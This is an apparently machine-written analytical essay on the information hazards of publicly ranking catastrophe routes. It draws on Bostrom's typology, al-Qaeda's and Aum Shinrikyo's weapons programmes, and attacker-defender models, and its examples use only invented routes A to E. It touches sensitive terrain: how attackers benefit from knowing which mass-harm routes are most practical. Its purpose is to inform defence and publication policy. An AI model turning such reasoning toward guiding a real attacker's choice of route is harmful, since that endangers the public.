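# Information hazards in publicly ranking which catastrophe routes are most practical

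## What a ranking of catastrophe routes contains and why it can be hazardous

A *catastrophe route*, or "route" for short, is a way someone could cause mass harm, traced from intention to effect. A *ranking* is any comparison that puts routes in order, or sorts them into bands, by feasibility, likelihood, severity of harm, or some mix of these. Governments, national academies, think tanks and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all produce such rankings, mostly because money and expert time are limited and someone has to decide which defences come first.

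The same list may interest an attacker. A *capable actor*, meaning a person, group or state with the skill and means to carry out at least some routes, also has limited money and time. Such an actor can use a published ranking to decide where to start, even if it contains no instructions. How much that matters depends on what the ranking contains, so it helps to look first at how analysts make one.

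### Threat models

A ranking is built from *threat models*, which are structured accounts of who might cause harm, by what route, and what stands in the way. AI developers adopted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. Analysts can start from a catastrophic outcome and ask how someone might bring it about, or start from a new capability and ask how someone might abuse it. Good threat modelling usually includes both. Analysts then use expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies to develop a scenario that specifies which tasks an attacker would need to complete and with what help.

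A ranking of routes by feasibility holds only for the kind of actor the analysts had in mind, because a route that a state laboratory could manage may be hopeless for a few amateurs. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that assessments of AI misuse routinely leave the attacker implicit or describe the attacker inconsistently. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

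A threat model also assumes that someone intends harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses this to distinguish it from risk modelling, which covers accidents as well. The distinction matters for publication because an attacker, unlike a flood or an accident, might change course in response to a published list.

Even a careful threat model covers only part of a route. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes the path to a catastrophe as often extremely complex and involving many things besides the AI model. The framework's scenarios describe one essential part of that path. A ranking contains much less detail, often only each route's position.

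### From threat models to an order

In outline, analysts list the routes, score each for feasibility and consequence, combine the two scores and sort by the result. Methods differ in how they score the routes and combine the scores, which affects what a high rank means.

The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the country's public risk register, describes in unusual detail how officials rank risks. They define a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. For malicious risks, they assess the intent of possible attackers, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and combine these into a percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years. They convert that percentage into a score from 1 to 5. Separately, they score the impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and economic damage,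 and combine the results into one number. Outside experts challenge the scores, and each score carries a confidence rating. Finally, officials plot likelihood against impact on logarithmic scales, where each step in likelihood is a fivefold increase.

To turn that grid into a single ranking, someone must decide how much extra harm makes up for a given drop in likelihood, and more data can't determine the answer.

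The US National Academies used a largely qualitative method to assess biodefense concerns about synthetic biology, with a committee combining several factors by judgement rather than arithmetic. *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017) set out a table with technologies and applications as rows and factors as columns, to help experts identify and prioritise concerns. The final report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), used four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actor would need, and how far defenders could mitigate the harm.

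The National Academies committee rated "concern" rather than threat or risk. The report's introduction explains that a threat requires both capability and intent, while risk means the likelihood and severity of harm. The committee had seen no intelligence on actual adversaries, so it claimed to assess neither. It helps readers of any ranking to know what it measures, since "top of the list" can mean easiest, likeliest, worst, or most worrying to a particular group of experts.

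An invented example illustrates the difference. If one kind of capable actor attempts each of five routes, A to E, the chances of success are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent respectively. **These numbers are not estimates, and the letters do not stand for real routes.** To compare practicality with harm, the table also gives each route an invented harm score, in arbitrary units, and the average harm per attempt, which is that score multiplied by the chance of success.

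| Route | Chance of success if attempted | Harm if it succeeds | Average harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 4% | 50 | 2.0 |
| C | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |
| D | 2% | 200 | 4.0 |
| E | 1% | 120 | 1.2 |

Sorted by practicality, the order is A, B, C, D, E. Sorted by harm, it is D, E, B, C, A, so the most practical route, A, is also the least harmful. Sorted by the product of the two, it is D, B, E, A, C. A defence ministry that wants to reduce the average harm per attempt would look at D first, while an actor who mainly wants to succeed at something would look at A.

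The first column also differs from the British likelihood score. It gives the chance of success *if* somebody makes the attempt, whereas the British percentage includes a judgement about whether anybody will. Route A could be the most practical of the five and still almost never happen, because nobody with the means wants what it would achieve. This matters for publication because a ranking can raise the danger without changing any of the five chances. If it moves an actor from C to A, the chance of success rises from 3 to 10 per cent and the average harm per attempt from 0.6 to 1.0. The harm scores are used only for this comparison, but the five chances also apply to the questions about publication.

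### Information hazards

The standard term for this kind of danger is *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition is narrower than casual use of the phrase because it covers only true information. If experts wrongly put route E at the top, an attacker who believes them wastes effort on a 1 per cent chance, and so do the defenders. Accuracy therefore makes a ranking useful to both sides. The definition is also broader than casual use because it requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a commentary on Bostrom's paper, points out that information can be hazardous even if no harm ever follows, and that it may still be worth sharing because the benefits are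 larger. Publishing a ranking that is an information hazard is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the way in which the information travels. Three of his six modes matter most here.

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details. The digits that open a safe are an example: whoever has them needs nothing else from the owner.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, without the details. Suppose a restaurant serves a dish that its rivals had thought impossible. They have no recipe, but they now know that one exists, and a good cook may work out the rest.
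- An *attention hazard* lies in pointing. The ideas or data are already "known", and the risk rises because someone has singled out an especially potent one.

The remaining modes concern bad examples that people imitate, what a message reveals about its sender, and vivid presentation that provokes feelings a dry account would not. They play little part in a technical ranking.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. The relevant class here is the *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent becomes more dangerous by learning something. His example is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when its members will return. Bostrom intends the two classifications to overlap. A ranking that helps an attacker is an enemy hazard in its effect and usually an attention hazard in how it works.

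### Why the comparison is the sensitive part

Burglary also provides a well-documented and fairly harmless example of an attention hazard. Metz (2010), in *When nobody's home and the whole world knows*, reported on Please Rob Me, a new website that collected public Twitter posts in which people shared their location through Foursquare and arranged them in a chronological list of "Recent Empty Homes". Time's *Please Rob Me* described the site as a dressed-up page of Twitter search results. CBS News noted that it gave no home addresses. Its founders wanted people to think twice about what they posted.

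Please Rob Me collected existing posts under a heading that gave readers a reason to look at them in a way few had before, though it published no new facts about anybody. The same page was both a warning to householders and a hint to burglars. A ranking of catastrophe routes is also both a warning and a hint. Because it orders its entries by practicality, rather than by time as Please Rob Me did, it also saves readers the work of finding the easiest ones.

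A ranking can therefore add information even when every route in it is already public, which weakens the defence that "it was all public already". Routes A to E might each appear in a textbook or newspaper without anyone having published an estimate that A is two and a half times as likely to succeed as B. US secrecy rules reflect the same principle. Executive Order 13292, since replaced, included a clause, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed an additional association that met the standard for secrecy and that the items did not reveal separately. A federal regulation that LegalFix reproduces as *§ 1203.302* contains the same test. These rules don't establish how much an attacker would gain from any given list, but they show that officials treat the association between public facts as information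 in its own right.

A ranking does slightly more than draw attention, because the order is itself a new expert judgement and a table of percentages is a kind of data. It is still chiefly an attention hazard as long as it gives only positions and the routes are familiar. This is no longer true when the authors explain their scores, because a note on why route A scores so well might identify the obstacle that has recently become easy to overcome, which would add an idea hazard or a data hazard.

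A ranking's feasibility ratings probably need the most care. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle and argues that the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous to release. Laypeople can often guess which outcomes would be terrible, but judging which attempts would work takes specialist knowledge and sometimes years of practical experience. If that argument is right, an attacker would learn more from a list of the most practical routes than from a list of the most harmful ones.

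The National Academies defended the openness of their 2018 report on the grounds that people regularly discuss such concepts in open meetings, and that the report's detail was "neither comprehensive nor enabling". This is a good answer to concerns about data hazards, but it largely does not address the attention hazard, which Bostrom defined for material that is already known and needs no detail. The committee may well have been right to publish anyway, but the case for publishing has to rest on the benefits, or on evidence that drawing attention to these concepts helps attackers very little.

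### Who makes rankings, and for whom

Most rankings are made for specific users. In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security asked the think tank RAND to identify the greatest natural and man-made risks to the country so that the department could set priorities among its missions. RAND (2018) published the method and summary sheets. The National Academies produced theirs for the Department of Defense and intended it to be read by other biodefence agencies as well. The UK Government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external counterpart, the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.

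AI developers rank dangers for their own use when they use threat models to decide which ones their safety frameworks should cover. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that qualify a danger for inclusion: the AI model adds to the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Sorting dangers this way produces a ranking with two bands, "in the framework" and "outside it", though few developers would call it a ranking.

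In each of these cases, the customer could have received the ranking privately. A department can set its budget using a secret document, and a company can test its models against threats it never names publicly. Publication also reaches outside scientists who might correct a score, local planners, firms that own vulnerable equipment, and voters, as well as capable actors. The National Academies' committee kept classified material out of its deliberations partly so that a wider community could take part during and after the study.

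The decision to publish depends on how much publication would help an attacker and how much defence it would produce that a private ranking would not. On the attacker's side, only *counterfactual help* counts, meaning what he gains beyond what he would have known or found anyway.

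## How a published ranking can help an attacker

There are countless ways to cause mass harm, so an attacker faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task" in finding the one most likely to achieve his goals. Anyone who directs him to a few especially potent methods has done part of the search for him, even if all of them were already in print.

Defenders, like attackers, look for the places where an attack would be most likely to work, often with more staff and better data. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. He sees a similar problem in military research. If a country develops a weapon and the design leaks, then in the next war "we battle our own inventions". More careful analysis therefore doesn't make a ranking safer to publish, and may make it more dangerous.

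Bostrom argues that this help can be large but doesn't estimate how large. A small calculation shows how much it can vary between attackers.

### The value of knowing where to start

Suppose an attacker makes a single attempt. His overall chance of success depends on which route he picks and how likely that route is to work:

**Expected success = the sum, over all routes, of (chance that he chooses the route) × (chance that it succeeds)**

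A ranking that gives only positions leaves the second factor alone. It works entirely by changing the first.

In the invented example, routes A to E succeed 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows nothing about them and picks one of the five at random has an expected success rate of 0.2 × (10 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 4 per cent. If he reads the ranking and chooses A, his chance of success is 10 per cent, a gain of 6 percentage points.

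Few attackers know nothing, though. Suppose this one already leans towards A, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing it and a 10 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. His expected chance of success before he reads the ranking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 7 per cent, so the ranking adds 3 percentage points instead of 6. This increase is the ranking's counterfactual help, and the more he could have learned from textbooks, colleagues or a chatbot, the smaller it is.

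| What the attacker would do without the ranking | Expected success without it | Expected success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Lean towards A (60%, and 10% on each other route) | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Choose A anyway | 10% | 10% | none |
| Choose E, wrongly thinking it the best | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

The bottom row is the worst case for a publisher. An accurate ranking helps an attacker with a firm but mistaken plan more than it helps an attacker with no plan, provided he believes the ranking.

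These gains also depend on how unequal the routes are. If all five succeeded 4 per cent of the time, the ranking would help nobody. If the attacker also had to consider fifteen routes that never work, a random choice would succeed only 1 per cent of the time, and the ranking would add 9 percentage points. The word "vast" therefore matters a good deal in Bostrom's argument, because directions help most when there are a few good options among a great many bad ones.

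The number of attempts matters too. An attacker who can try two different routes, with independent chances of success, goes from about 7.9 per cent to 13.6 per cent if he follows the ranking. One who can try all five has an 18.7 per cent chance of at least one success whatever order he tries them in, so the ranking saves him only time and money. (Those savings could still be important, because the police might catch him between attempts.)

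### Which actors gain most

The five chances are for a capable actor. For someone with only a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out any route competently, each is 100 times smaller. He succeeds 0.04 per cent of the time if he chooses at random and 0.1 per cent of the time if he follows the ranking. The ranking still makes him two and a half times as likely to succeed, but it raises his chance by 6 in 10,000, compared with 6 in 100 for the capable actor. If he already leaned towards A, it raises his chance by 3 in 10,000.

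In general, an attacker's gain from a published ranking is his chance of competent execution multiplied by the gap between the best route and what he would have managed without the ranking, so it is large only when both are large. A state weapons programme may execute well, but it has its own analysts and probably knows roughly what the order is. A lone amateur is likely to fail at whatever he picks, even if the ranking is new to him. The actor with the most to gain is a group with money, discipline and trained people that is new to this kind of harm and hasn't yet worked out where to begin. This conclusion follows from the formula and isn't evidence of how many such groups exist.

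Treating skill as one number for all routes is a simplification. Suppose the amateur's chance of competent execution is 1 in 100 for A to D but 1 in 2 for E, which needs little training. E is now his best route, with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, compared with 0.1 per cent for A. If he follows a ranking that analysts made with capable actors in mind, he does worse than the roughly 0.14 per cent he would get by picking at random. So a ranking can mislead attackers it wasn't made for. A ranking made specifically for unskilled actors would be more useful to them than one would expect from the low average, and its publishers should be more careful with it.

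The formula also assumes that an attempt will be made, and it leaves out attackers who change their plans when defences improve. A publication could matter more by prompting an attempt that would not otherwise have happened. The most often cited historical evidence is about this possibility.

### Al-Qaeda's message of 1999

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul, bought two computers for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which drew on Cullison's article in The Atlantic that year, someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* recounts the Journal's report that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

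One of the documents was a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his organisation had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna (Combating Terrorism Center, 2009), quotes the message from Cullison's article.

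Al-Zawahiri's message fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard very closely. By his account, his enemies had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, so the idea was not new. People's worry about the weapons, particularly about how easy they would be to make, caught his attention. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) uses the message as its first example of how information can cause harm.

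Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a programme in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the microbiologist they recruited made little progress and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the US-led intervention in October 2001. An attempt to restart the work in Indonesia failed when the scientist approached there refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested the programme's head in December 2001.

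Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually good evidence that warnings can influence attackers, because researchers rarely get to read an attacker's private account of his reasons. He was writing to a colleague and had no obvious motive for giving his enemies the credit.

This evidence is one sentence by one man, and there are other accounts of how al-Qaeda's interest began. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which received worldwide news coverage independently of threat analysts. Pita and Gunaratna think the "enemy" in the message may have been William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who had given a dramatic demonstration on television in November 1997. They also report that al-Qaeda had had a committee for weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and that bin Laden declared acquiring such weapons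 a religious duty in 1998. Al-Qaeda seems to have wanted to cause mass harm before it heard the warnings, so they probably influenced its choice of route more than its decision to look for one.

In terms of the formula, the warnings made al-Qaeda more likely to choose a particular route, but its chance of succeeding by that route turned out to be low, so the warnings may even have wasted its time. This is easier to say in hindsight. In 2005, the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction concluded that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had estimated, and it took an invasion to stop it.

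Calling the case an information hazard is also problematic, because the term covers only true information. Al-Zawahiri concluded that these weapons were simple to make, which was false for his organisation. An accurate ranking of what a group like al-Qaeda could manage might have led him to a different route, perhaps a worse one. The case is therefore fair evidence that public alarm can direct an attacker's attention, but much weaker evidence that an attacker who follows expert judgement does more harm. The alarm also consisted of public statements that did not compare routes.

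### Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of execution

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test of whether choosing a route is the hard part, because it had far more money than al-Qaeda's programme and tried for longer. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, examined how the cult tried to develop weapons and what went wrong. The research included long interviews with key members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarised its findings on the biological programme. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned the members about this programme in detail, since it seemed to have failed.

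The initial choice took almost no time. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, asked his followers what the most potent poison was, and one of them told him. Asahara later ordered them to acquire it.

The cult tried for years to carry out its biological plans and never succeeded. It spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The group abandoned one approach for another, then returned to the first, and the biological programme apparently never harmed anyone. Bleek particularly emphasises the members' lack of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through repeated practice and can't easily get from a text. He also thinks that if the cult had overcome any one obstacle, the next would probably have stopped it.

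This helps explain how the chance of competent execution could be as low as 1 in 100. If an attacker has to get through four stages in a row, with a one in three chance of success at each, the chance of completing all four is about 1 in 80. A ranking that gives only the order of the routes doesn't help with any of those stages.

So the study supports the view that execution was Aum's main obstacle, but it doesn't show that choosing a method was easy. Asahara quickly learned which poison was most potent, but that is a question about severity, and many people could have given him a plausible answer. He didn't ask what his followers were capable of, and they were bad at judging this themselves. Several visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and members were also drawn to the idea of mirrors several miles across that would float in space and reflect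 the sun's rays. A realistic list of what was practical for a group with their skills would have ruled out many of these ideas. Aum therefore fits the fourth row of the table, the attacker who is wrongly convinced of E, although the help such a list would have given must be multiplied by the group's small chance of competent execution.

According to Bleek, Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a deliberate attempt to lure groups like his into unproductive work. Bleek doubts that the US government planned this. But Asahara and al-Zawahiri had both listened to American warnings about the same broad class of weapon, and neither caused any known harm with the weapons of that kind he tried to develop.

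Two failures can't show that alarm is harmless. Bleek warns against generalising from a group as strange as Aum, and he attributes its failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. Aum also kept trying after each failure, and a ranking is more useful to an attacker who makes several attempts than to one who gives up after the first. Still, the two cases suggest that these groups lacked something else more than the help a ranking gives.

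### The objection that attackers already have the ideas

A broader objection is that publishing ideas tells attackers nothing, because they can think of the ideas themselves. This objection was publicly tested twice in the United States in the years after the September 2001 attacks.

In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (2006), security expert Bruce Schneier used the term "movie-plot threats" for fears based on very specific attack scenarios. He considered it silly to build national security policy around them. In April 2006 he held a contest on his blog for the best one. The contest was meant to be absurd, but also to make the point that security measures don't make people safer if they work only when somebody correctly guesses the terrorists' next move.

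Readers sent hundreds of entries to Schneier's contest. Some complained that he was giving terrorists free ideas, Adweek reported. *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"* (Schneier) mentions e-mails from people who thought their ideas too terrifying to post publicly, a few of whom wouldn't tell even him. In *Movie Plot Threat Contest* (Schneier, 2006), he argued that attacks are much harder than most people think, because it is hard to find willing recruits, coordinate a plan and carry it out. The Aum case supports the same conclusion.

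Steven Levitt, the University of Chicago economist who co-wrote *Freakonomics*, repeated the experiment with a much larger audience in August 2007. On his blog's first day at the New York Times, he described how he thought a terrorist with limited resources could cause the most fear, and asked readers for better ideas. He suggested that posting them might be a public service. TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror* quotes his reasoning that the blog's readers presumably included far more opponents of terror than terrorists, so those who fight terror could plan for the scenarios in advance.

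Levitt's post had just under 600 comments by early the next afternoon. Many were earnest suggestions, while others attacked him for asking. Ingram (2007), in *Freakonomics gives trolling lessons*, lists a New York Post editorial and a scathing Huffington Post entry among the reactions, and notes that dozens of commenters just wanted to know what this had to do with economics. In a second Freakonomics post, *Terrorism, Part II*, Levitt said that his correspondents couldn't decide whether he was "a moron, a traitor, or both".

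He wrote that terrorists presumably spend their days thinking up plots, and that there is a virtually infinite supply of very simple ones. A shortage of ideas could therefore hardly explain why the United States had gone six years without a major attack. He thought it more likely that the terrorists were incompetent or weren't really trying to spread terror, although he allowed that prevention might also have played a part.

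Levitt and Bostrom both hold that there are more ways to do harm than anyone could list. Levitt concludes that one more idea is of no use to an attacker, while Bostrom thinks directions about which ideas to pursue could help him a lot. Which conclusion holds depends on how much the options differ in how well they work. Levitt was probably right about the small, low-technology attacks he had in mind, because many of them would work about equally well, and ranking equal options doesn't help an attacker. Catastrophe routes are different if most attempts to cause harm on that scale fail, as the experience of al-Qaeda and Aum suggests. An attacker could then have many ideas and still not know which of them is worth his money.

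The two blogs are also a poor test of this because they published hundreds of unsorted suggestions from the public, which barely shorten an attacker's search and may even lengthen it. Schneier did intend to pick a winner, but he meant the contest as absurd humour. The same suggestions would have been far more sensitive if specialists had sorted them by how likely each was to work.

Bostrom's reply to "they already know" is that each new discussion of a public idea increases its *salience*, or how readily it comes to mind. He adds that an adversary may take the amount of discussion as a sign of how promising the idea is. Al-Zawahiri's message is the best evidence for this reply. Information about biological weapons had been public for decades, but by his account he looked into them only because his enemies kept voicing concern about them.

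However, Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A ranking with a conspicuous blank at the top could attract attention in the same way.

### The cost of revealing something early

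Even if attackers would eventually find something out, it might take them years. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance for discussion groups of people new to biosecurity includes a worked example, which they call contrived but illustrative, of the harm that losing those years might cause.

Suppose a threat that nobody has thought of yet accounts for 5 per cent of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If everyone keeps quiet, somebody will rediscover it in exactly 10 years and it will become widely known, leaving the world exposed for the remaining 20. If someone reveals it today, the world will be exposed for all 30 years, which is 50 per cent longer. If risk grows in proportion to the time exposed, the risk from this threat rises by half, and the total risk rises by half of 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent.

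Bakerlee and Alexanian write that this could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total 30-year risk, which is a different and usually much larger amount. A rise of 2.5 per cent is relative to whatever the risk was before, while a rise of 2.5 percentage points is added directly to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years is 10 per cent. This threat's share is 5 per cent of that, or half a percentage point. Early disclosure raises the share to three-quarters of a point and the total to 10.25 per cent. Adding 2.5 percentage points would instead make it 12.5 per cent, ten times the increase. The two versions agree only if the original risk was 100 per cent. (The authors' figure would also be right if the threat had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, but they describe it as a share of the total.)

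The corrected figure is still large for a single disclosure, but it depends heavily on the assumption that rediscovery would take ten years. In the table, the threat's original share stays at 5 per cent and only the time until rediscovery changes.

| Years until someone else would reveal it | Years of exposure if nobody reveals it now | Added exposure if someone does | Rise in total risk, relative to itself |
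|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 7% | about 0.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 200% | 10% |

Bakerlee and Alexanian give some reason to think that the wait for an idea to emerge can be long. They point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, although the idea seemed so obvious afterwards that Thomas Henry Huxley called himself stupid for having missed it. They suggest that the bicycle may also have come later than it could have. But few people were looking for these ideas in the right way, and a threat that many specialists are already looking for could emerge much sooner.

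The example also concerns an entirely new threat, and it assumes that nobody uses the extra ten years to build a defence, which is what a person who discloses a threat usually hopes will happen. A ranking of familiar routes reveals only the experts' judgement of their order, so the relevant delay is the time a capable actor would have needed to work out that order alone. The delay and the resulting harm are close to zero if he already had a good idea of the order, but the delay is ten years if he would have spent a decade on E.

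## What a ranking does for defence, and when publishing it adds to that

Defenders can waste a decade on route E too, and a ranking is mainly meant to prevent this. Without one, they tend to spread their effort evenly or follow the latest scare. Rivera's *A Bioterror Risk-Assessment Methodology*, a letter to The Scientist about security at biology laboratories, argues that a sound assessment helps people set priorities, choose protection and justify their level of security. US rules at the time required the same measures for every agent on an official list, although Rivera says most experts did not think the agents were equally dangerous.

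### One defence and five routes

Suppose a government has money to defend only one of the five invented routes, and that a defence cuts a route's chance of success to a fifth of what it was. Attackers have not seen any ranking and choose at random, so with no defence they succeed 4 per cent of the time. If the government also chooses at random, they succeed 3.36 per cent of the time. If it uses a private ranking to choose A, that route's chance drops from 10 to 2 per cent, and the average becomes (2 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 5, or 2.4 per cent. With the ranking, the same defence prevents 1.6 successes per 100 attempts instead of 0.64, which is two and a half times as many.

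Now suppose the government publishes the ranking but still defends only A. Attackers who have read the ranking and can see that A is defended move to B, where they succeed 4 per cent of the time. They would have had the same success rate with no ranking and no defence, so publication has cancelled the whole benefit of defending A.

Publication might also increase the budget. If voters or legislators read the ranking and agree to pay for defences on A, B and C, an attacker's best remaining chance is 2 per cent, lower than under the private ranking.

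| Routes the government defends | Ranking private, attackers choose at random | Ranking public, attackers choose the best route left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 10% |
| A | 2.4% | 4% |
| A and B | 1.76% | 3% |
| A, B and C | 1.28% | 2% |
| All five | 0.8% | 2% |

Publishing the ranking therefore has to lead to two extra defences before it does better than a private ranking that leads to one. The right-hand column never falls below 2 per cent, because A still works that often after the government defends it. If officials could have paid for two defences in secret, no amount of public support would make publishing the better choice.

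These results depend heavily on how little the attackers know. Suppose that a share of them, *p*, already know the order and can see the defences. With a private ranking and a defence on A, those attackers succeed 4 per cent of the time and the others 2.4 per cent, so the average is 2.4 + 1.6*p*. If publication wins just one more defence, attackers succeed 3 per cent of the time, which is an improvement if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. If every attacker already knows the order, publishing costs nothing and any extra defence is a gain. But publication that wins no defence and corrects no error never helps, whatever *p* is. **A public ranking is worth its cost only when it produces defences or corrections that a private one would not.**

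The example assumes that every attacker is capable, makes one attempt and cares only about succeeding, and that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the government publishes. It also assumes that each defence costs the same, works at once and affects only one route, and that every attacker reads a published ranking and believes it. If some attackers don't, publishing does less harm than the table suggests, and if the ranking inspires new attackers, it does more.

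The example also assumes that a private ranking stays private, although a large defence is hard to hide and might reveal the order. This matters little here, because an attacker who sees the defence on A learns which route the government worries about most, but not which of the others to try. If he avoids A and knows nothing else, he chooses among the other four routes and succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent if he doesn't see the defence.

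### Attackers who respond to defences

The move from A to B is the central idea of *attacker-defender models*, which treat both sides as making choices and let each respond to the other. One such model appears in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a chapter of a review that the council carried out for the US government. (The council conducts studies for the National Academies.) The model has three stages:

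1. The defender chooses investments, which are too large to hide.
2. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack with the greatest expected damage.
3. The defender limits that damage with whatever the earlier investments provided.

At the first stage, the defender looks for the investments that make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible:

**Choose the defences that minimise (the greatest damage an attacker can still expect, after the defender's best response)**

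If this rule uses the attacker's chance of success instead of damage, and the government can afford only one defence, it selects A, because defending any other route leaves him his 10 per cent chance. The model then predicts that he will choose B. His choice is calculated, so nobody has to estimate beforehand how likely he is to choose each route. The council gives the example of terrorists who switch from hijacking aircraft to bombing them once protective measures make hijacking less likely to work.

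A fixed ranking therefore goes out of date as soon as somebody acts on it. Once the government has defended A, the order is B at 4 per cent, C at 3, A and D level at 2, and E at 1. An official who kept spending on A because it headed the original list would waste money. An attacker who used that list without noticing the defence would choose A and succeed half as often as one who noticed it and chose B.

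This suggests that hiding the defences can be more useful than hiding the ranking. The council proposes hiding a defender's ability to limit damage if that ability would change the ranking of attacks, because an attacker who doesn't know about it will choose badly. Otherwise there is little point in hiding it, because the attacker would make the same choice anyway.

In a variation on the example, everybody knows the ranking, but the government can conceal which route it has defended. It defends A with a probability of 82 per cent and B with a probability of 18 per cent, and attackers know these odds but not which route it chose. Each route then gives attackers about a 3.4 per cent chance of success, compared with the 4 per cent they get from B when they can see that A is defended.

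The council describes its model as very conservative because it prepares the defender for the worst choice an attacker could make. The model also assumes the attacker knows which choice that is, and this assumption was disputed in the case of a real ranking.

### A classified ranking and its reviewers

A presidential directive of April 2004 told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, according to the National Research Council, and finished the report on it that October. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) says that a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, did the work. DHS originally classified the report as secret.

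The main product was a ranking of 28 biological agents. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains how analysts calculated it. They drew a 17-stage *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. Experts estimated the probability of every branch, and analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, or scenario, to get its overall probability. They then multiplied that by the scenario's expected number of deaths and combined the results for all of an agent's scenarios. One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. A computer repeated the calculation 500 times with different values from the experts' ranges, which gave an average and a spread for each agent. DHS then divided all the results by a single number so that the averages added up to 1.

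A National Research Council committee reviewed this method at DHS's request and concluded in 2008 that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

The most important fault was in how DHS modelled the attacker. It had borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety, in which a valve fails with some probability and doesn't adapt to the operators' precautions. The committee objected that terrorists watch a country's defences and look for weaknesses, so analysts should calculate the probability that they choose a course of action, rather than take it from experts as an input.

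Suppose analysts correctly believe that attackers will choose A, one of the invented routes, but assume they will still choose it after it is defended. The analysts will calculate that a defence on A cuts the success rate from 10 to 2 per cent, a benefit of 8 percentage points. In fact the attackers move to B and succeed 4 per cent of the time, so the benefit is only 6 points and the analysts have overstated it by a third.

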